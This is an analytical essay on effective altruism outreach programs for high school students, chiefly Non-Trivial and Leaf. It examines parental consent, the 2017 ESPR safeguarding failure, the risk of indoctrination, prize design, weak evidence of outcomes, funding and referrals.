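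A careful tutor would suggest keeping chemistry for now in either case, because most British medical schools require it and changing back could take an extra year. That advice is harder to give if the program counts changed career plans as a success. The parents may also have influenced the student unduly. If they had always assumed the student would be a doctor, and the student had never felt able to refuse, the course might have given the student a first real choice.

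### What parents agree to

One commenter noticed that Shlegeris's list of downsides left out how parents might react. Teenagers who discover EA might give away their pocket money, move abroad or change their career plans, and angry parents could organise against the program at school or on social media. The commenter was mostly worried about EA's reputation. A better reason to involve parents is that they know the child, have no stake in the program, and may notice if something goes wrong.

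Organisations differ on whether older teenagers need a parent's permission to take part. Media Trust's *Safeguarding Policy* (2025) requires it for participants under 16 but lets 16- and 17-year-olds sign for themselves. Apart Research (2025), an AI safety organisation that sometimes admits school students to programs designed for adults, requires a parent's written permission for everyone under 18. It also promises parents a clear description of the program, including how the mentoring works and who supervises it.

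The content of the consent form matters at least as much as the age limit. National Youth Agency's *Informed consent* says parents need enough information to understand the nature of a program, its risks and the safety measures. For an online course on AI risk, the nature of the program surely includes any hope that students will change their careers. A parent who signed up a child for "research skills" has not agreed to that. Parents should at least know what the organisers want. This doesn't require giving them a veto over every idea a 17-year-old hears, which few schools would accept.

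### The 2017 camp and what followed

The best-documented safeguarding failure in these programs happened at ESPR in 2017. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which helped run the camp, described it in a public statement in March 2019. CFAR had let a man assist at the camp even though many of its staff felt that he was sometimes manipulative and often dismissive of ordinary ethical norms. The staff did not yet know of any allegations of abuse.

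The man invited an underage student to leave the camp early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. He had first persuaded a CFAR employee to ask the camp director for permission to invite the student. By the time several other staff members stepped in to stop the plan, the student had already decided not to go. CFAR did not invite the man back to youth programs. It still allowed him at some other events, which it later called a mistake.

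In September 2018, public posts accused him of abusing former partners. CFAR considered the allegations credible and, about a year after the camp, told ESPR's students and their parents about them. It believed that he had harmed no students, and the student he had invited did not feel harmed. CFAR still called the invitation "a clear violation of common sense ethics" and said it had spent little time vetting volunteers or guests. Nobody had searched online for his past writings, which might have revealed that other communities had expelled him. CFAR adopted policies to make it easier for staff to raise concerns and veto invitations. One critic welcomed the candid final account but complained that it came six months after the first apology, which had made the mistakes look milder than they were.

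A commenter on Shlegeris's post thought the incident deserved much more than the post's brief mention of abuse risk, and that nobody should pursue more outreach of this kind without strong assurance that the organisers had learned the right lessons. That is a reasonable demand of any residential camp. Mainstream programs have many rules to follow. Sutton Trust's *Young Person Safeguarding Policy* (2024), for example, draws on the Safeguarding Vulnerable Groups Act and official guidance for out-of-school settings. Running a program online rules out physical trips, such as one to the desert, but Stanford University's *Guidelines for Online Minors Programs* warn that the risks of working with minors in person are also present online. Stanford tells adults to avoid one-on-one contact unless the activity requires it, as private tutoring does. Mentoring programs therefore need clear rules about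 who can speak to a student alone.

In December 2021, the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an organisation that supports the movement, asked anyone running or planning an EA, longtermist or rationality program for high school students to get in touch. One of the contacts was Low, who had helped run SHIC. The team thought school outreach might be very promising and offered advice and introductions to other organisers. It said working with minors carried extra risks that were worth tracking and reducing, but it did not think they normally justified significantly changing, delaying or scaling down a project.

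The same team wrote in *For Group Organisers*, an undated CEA guide, that the risks of something going wrong with a minor "should be taken very seriously". The team was still writing its safeguarding advice, and in the meantime it offered to check the adults involved against its "ask first" list, which records people who have caused problems elsewhere in the movement.

These positions are compatible, since an organiser can take a risk seriously and deal with it without much delay. But the advice against slowing down is hard to accept for a residential camp that has not yet vetted its staff. Spending a few weeks checking references and searching for people's names online would be a small burden compared with what could go wrong. An "ask first" list also includes only people someone has already reported. CFAR's panel received its first complaint about the man in January 2018, months after the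 camp, so a list based on such complaints would not have stopped him from working there.

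## How Non-Trivial answered the concerns

Non-Trivial launched in July 2022 as a website with a free course called "How to (actually) change the world". Students took the course without meeting anyone, so it could hardly have repeated the failure at ESPR. The lessons took five to ten minutes each, included quizzes, and covered subjects such as how much good a donation can do and why most attempts to help don't work. The founder, Peter McIntyre, asked readers of the EA Forum for critical feedback and received a lot of it.

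One reader felt that the site talked down to them. The first question was simple arithmetic, and a later yes-or-no question was about whether a well-known malaria charity was likely to be helping the world. The site reminded them of a compulsory values class at school, which they had skipped even though they agreed with it. Another reader thought that compulsory quizzes would have put them off as a teenager, because quizzes give the impression that the organisers know better and the student is there to be judged. McIntyre replied that the quizzes were the most popular feature among the users interviewed so far, and that anyone could get past one by entering a dummy answer.

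A third complaint, more directly about influence, concerned a lesson that asked which of two people saved more lives. A reader chose one, and the site responded "not quite". The reader thought the question had no right answer, and that marking it made sense only if the team wanted to impose its authority. The expected answer may well have been based on a calculation. But teenagers can't argue with a quiz, so when it marks a debatable judgement wrong, they mostly learn what the organisers believe.

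### From lessons to projects

The fellowship that replaced the course in 2023 gave students much more room to disagree. They chose their own research, policy or entrepreneurial project. The fellowship offered a $500 scholarship and up to $30,000 in prizes for the whole group. McIntyre told applicants that they needed no background in EA and that the prizes would depend on a project's progress, promise and presentation.

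It also brought in money, mentors and competition, which the course had lacked. A commenter on the launch post pointed out that the admissions puzzles favoured native English speakers. The commenter added that showing applicants their scores would encourage them to game the test and could make some feel inadequate. The worry about gaming was reasonable, since in 2026 the organisers excluded applicants for verified dishonesty for the first time.

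Fellows could in principle choose any project, but Non-Trivial had a clear view about which problems mattered most. In its October 2023 job advertisement, it described its mission as building a community to work on the most pressing problems, "which we believe are currently existential risks like advanced AI", and hoped to hire people enthusiastic about reducing those risks. The EA Forum's *Non-Trivial* page lists six research write-ups from September 2023 to February 2024. Three are about AI, one is about refuge bunkers after a nuclear war, one asks whether quantum computing could reduce existential risk, and one describes a psychological scale for open-minded reasoning. Fellows with a project on malaria had less reason to post it on that forum, so the list probably exaggerates the focus on existential risk. Still, a 16-year-old who knew what the organisers believed could easily have guessed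 which topics would impress them.

### The review of "intellectual autonomy"

In December 2024 Non-Trivial reported that it had reviewed participants' intellectual autonomy, meaning whether they were forming their own views of the ideas they encountered, "particularly those associated with effective altruism". The review led to several changes, which Non-Trivial described in one sentence.

Non-Trivial rewrote three of the worksheets that guide students through choosing a project, aiming to improve their choices. This is its most direct answer to Samuel Ratnam, the former fellow who said the worksheets felt like indoctrination. Non-Trivial reported that students' ratings of the worksheets' usefulness rose from 6.8 to 7.8 out of 10 after the change. The ratings don't settle Ratnam's complaint, because students could find a worksheet very useful even if it led them all to the same answer. Comparing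 the old and new versions would help, as would counting the topics students chose before and after the change.

Non-Trivial also made the prize rubric cause-agnostic, meaning that judges should not favour one problem, such as AI risk, over another, such as global health. This did more than any other change to stop prize money from depending on agreement with Non-Trivial's views. The projects Non-Trivial highlighted that year included a dengue forecast, a method for detecting plant diseases and a tool for analysing how people with Alzheimer's walk, as well as work on biosecurity and on scenarios in which the sky darkens.

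The prizes in 2026 were a bit less neutral. *Meet the next generation of high impact leaders and researchers*, an invitation posted on the EA Forum that July, announced several $10,000 scholarships and eight topic-specific awards. Four of the eight sponsors work mainly on AI, two on animals and one on biosecurity, and the last is 80,000 Hours. None specialises in global health. The topic-specific awards totalled only about $7,000, compared with $42,000 for the main scholarships, so they can't have distorted the incentives much. The judges may matter more, because the organisers recruited some of them through the same post, and a neutral rubric can't do much to correct for judges who find AI projects more exciting.

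Non-Trivial's remaining changes were about dissent. It rewrote the curriculum to include more criticism of EA, and it held events and online discussions on the subject. This is better than leaving students to find the critics themselves, and it gives doubtful students some evidence that doubt is allowed. How well it works depends on who presents the criticism. A committed EA who raises five objections and answers all of them may leave students more convinced. That year's guest speakers, whom students rated highly, included Peter Singer and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who warns about AI risk. Both are excellent choices for a seminar, but neither was there to argue against EA or AI safety.

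None of the listed changes dealt with disclosure. The explanation of Non-Trivial's links to EA that Arjun praised in *The Road You Might Want To Take* is on a separate "inspiration page". *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* reports that Leaf took a similar approach in 2023, leaving EA off the pages advertising its programs but highlighting it on its "About" page and in its FAQ. On a fundraising page written partly for parents, Non-Trivial promises exceptional peers and research experience that helps students stand out, but it does not mention EA. Adding a sentence about EA there would be an easy improvement.

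### Safeguarding

Non-Trivial wrote new risk assessments for its programs in 2024, updated the old ones and had lawyers review them. This was a sensible process, but the announcement did not describe the risks or the rules, such as who may message a student privately. A legal review may establish only that an organisation has met its legal duties.

The rules matter because Non-Trivial advertises one-on-one mentoring. Leaf and Non-Trivial also employed a total of 42 young adults in the year to late summer 2026, some not much older than the students. In its 2025 funding request, Leaf named a safeguarding lead and listed "No major disasters!" among its achievements.

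Non-Trivial's spring 2026 program admitted 532 of 3,823 applicants, and 417 of them finished. The organisers said they had received no reports of harm from content, ideology or dealings with other people through either the feedback form or the anonymous form. The lack of reports is encouraging, but it can't rule out rare problems. Even if every harmed student reported the harm, a true rate of about 0.7% (an average of three students in 417) would produce no reports about one time in twenty. If only one harmed student in ten filled in a form, the same would be true of a rate of about 7%. The 115 students who did not finish may also have been less likely to see the feedback form. The statement covered only the spring program, not the longer summer fellowship.

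### Why good universities prove little

Around 57% of Non-Trivial's fellows go to an Ivy League university or one ranked in the world's top ten, and its fundraising page lists this figure under "Proven outcomes". The same page gives an acceptance rate of 0.75% and an average score of 1560 out of 1600 on the SAT, the American university admissions test. Such students were likely to get into famous universities without Non-Trivial.

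The figures in the December 2024 review show how little there is to go on:

| Group | Average SAT score | At a top university, of those admitted to any | Number with university data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 fellows | 1564 | 67% | 48 |
| 2024 fellows | 1558 | 43% | 37 |
| 2024 finalists | 1533 | 20% | 20 |

Finalists were students who reached the earlier stage of the program. The gap between 43% and 20% may not be an effect of the fellowship. The 20% is four people, and with groups this small, the margin of error on the gap is about 24 percentage points either way, so there might be no difference. The fellows also had higher test scores, which is partly why Non-Trivial chose them.

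Timing is a bigger problem. The data on the 2024 fellows seem to come from a survey at the end of the July cohort. Most students starting university that autumn would have had their offers before July, so the fellowship can't have helped them get in.

Non-Trivial said its participants were too young for it to measure their direct impact. It based its own case on stories from alumni who credited it with some of their success, on students' ratings of the program, and on the talent it attracted, rather than on universities. In 2024, fellows rated it 9.2 out of 10 for helping them engage with the question of how they could make a difference. The stories came partly from a survey of earlier fellows and of finalists, to which 164 of 454 people (36%) replied. As with the forum testimony, those with good news were probably more likely to answer.

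### Comparing students near the line

Atlas could have run a better test by comparing students who got in with those who narrowly missed a place. Suppose a program admits everyone who scores at least 80 on its application. Students who score 79 and 81 are almost the same, and one puzzle or a bad night's sleep may explain the gap, but only one gets in. If the organisers follow both groups for a few years and find that 30% of those just above the line work on a pressing problem, compared with 20% of those just below it, the program probably accounts for most of the 10-percentage-point difference.

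The method requires a score that decides who gets in, and organisers who follow up with rejected students as persistently as accepted ones. It also reveals little about the best applicants, who score well above the cutoff. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, a post about a university program, suggests that rejection itself may make people less willing to get involved. If so, the comparison would make the program look better than it is. A lottery among borderline applicants would remove doubt about whether the two groups were alike, but the losers might still be discouraged.

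The main obstacle for Non-Trivial is sample size. It would need about 290 students on each side of the line to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%. The summer fellowship accepted only 137 people in 2026, so Non-Trivial would have to pool several years of data. The spring program is large enough to reach that number in a year or two, but a few weeks of training would probably have a smaller effect.

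Leaf already tried this in 2023, when it worked with the researcher Michael Noetel to compare students it had accepted to a one-week residential program with those it had narrowly rejected, adjusting for the remaining differences between them. After three months there were some positive changes, but too few to justify the cost, and Leaf called the results "disappointing". It lowered its estimate of the program's cost-effectiveness to about a third of that for the previous year's residential. Leaf indefinitely stopped prioritising residential programs, and its director applied for other jobs.

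The program and its follow-up were both short, so the results don't carry over directly to eight weeks of supervised research. This is still the most careful test any of these organisations has reported, and the results were worse than the organisers hoped. Leaf deserves credit for running the test, publishing the results and acting on them.

The evidence for the online courses that took over is weaker. Leaf relied on application numbers, high ratings and students' reports that their plans had changed. In winter 2026, 82.5% of its students said their views on the most pressing global problems had shifted. But when Leaf's 2025 students answered the same question about priorities before and after their course, their views had barely changed on average. Some students' views may have shifted in opposite directions and cancelled out, or people may overestimate how much a course they enjoyed has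 changed them.

### Who paid

Between 2022 and October 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended three grants to Non-Trivial totaling about $2.6 million. Its page *Non-Trivial — Fellowship Program* (2023) lists them under building capacity to address global catastrophic risks. Then Good Ventures, the foundation that provided most of Open Philanthropy's money, stopped funding high school programs. Non-Trivial called the resulting funding gap unexpected. The gap was about $360,000 for 2025, enough for another 100 fellows, and about $1 million for 2026.

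Open Philanthropy's lead grantmaker for Non-Trivial still wanted someone to fund the program, saying it was "filling what is currently a pretty neglected niche" and that, by Open Philanthropy's estimates, it met the bar for cost-effectiveness in this kind of outreach. The grantmaker had seen more of the data than the public has, but had also backed the program.

The published statements don't support reading Good Ventures' exit as a judgement on recruiting teenagers. In a general announcement about leaving several small areas, Good Ventures said that working on so many causes had stretched its leaders too thin and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. The announcement did not mention high school programs. Good Ventures' *Non-Trivial — Exit Grant* (2025) records a final grant of $916,374 over two years, awarded that April, and gives no reason for the exit.

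Leaf was short of money too. It asked for $90,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, and raised nothing. Carina Initiatives, a philanthropic funder, then supported Leaf's courses and later became the main multi-year funder of the combined organisation. Non-Trivial advertised for a new chief executive in July 2025, and Jonah Boucher, a former high school teacher who was already running Leaf, took over. McIntyre stayed on as an adviser. The two programs remain separate.

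These programs are now fairly cheap. Non-Trivial's 2026 programs cost about $300,000 in total. Even if that had all been spent on the 125 students who completed the summer fellowship, it would be $2,400 each, a small fraction of what Atlas spent per fellow. Leaf's two 2026 cohorts had 684 graduates, and parents paid $104,000 in fees, about $29,000 more than the courses' direct costs. Parents who pay are also in a better position to ask questions, which may do some good.

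### Referrals

The combined organisation also has to satisfy the groups it sends people to. By late summer 2026, it had made more than 1,500 individual referrals of alumni to "high impact organizations" that year. A question on its application forms had also led to over 15,000 newsletter subscriptions for six organisations, including 80,000 Hours. Boucher has offered to search the alumni database for students about to start at a particular university, so that organisers there can contact them.

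Students often want referrals. A 17-year-old who has spent the summer on pandemic preparedness will be glad to hear about a biosecurity fellowship, and a school careers office would also mention it if it knew of one. The organisers' list of alumni successes includes Fulbright and Goldwater scholarships and new global health charities as well as jobs in AI safety. Referrals are compatible with students forming their own views, provided the students know about the arrangement and the staff would work as hard to help someone who wanted to study malaria or become a doctor.

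The newsletter question is harder to defend. Applicants see it while competing for a place that most of them won't get, and some will suspect that ticking the box helps. The organisers could avoid this by asking after they have made their decisions. Money could add to the pressure. In 2025 Leaf was exploring sponsorship from partner organisations that it could direct its applicants and "most promising fellows" to. A program funded this way would have less to offer its sponsors whenever a good student considered AI safety carefully and chose medicine instead.

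Non-Trivial had chosen a measure for 2025 under which that student would count as a success. It planned to ask participants how much they agreed with the statement "I felt empowered to choose the problem I research", and made this the main test of its first goal for the year. The organisers' public summary for 2026 gives totals for referrals and newsletter subscriptions but no score for that question, though they offer more data on request.
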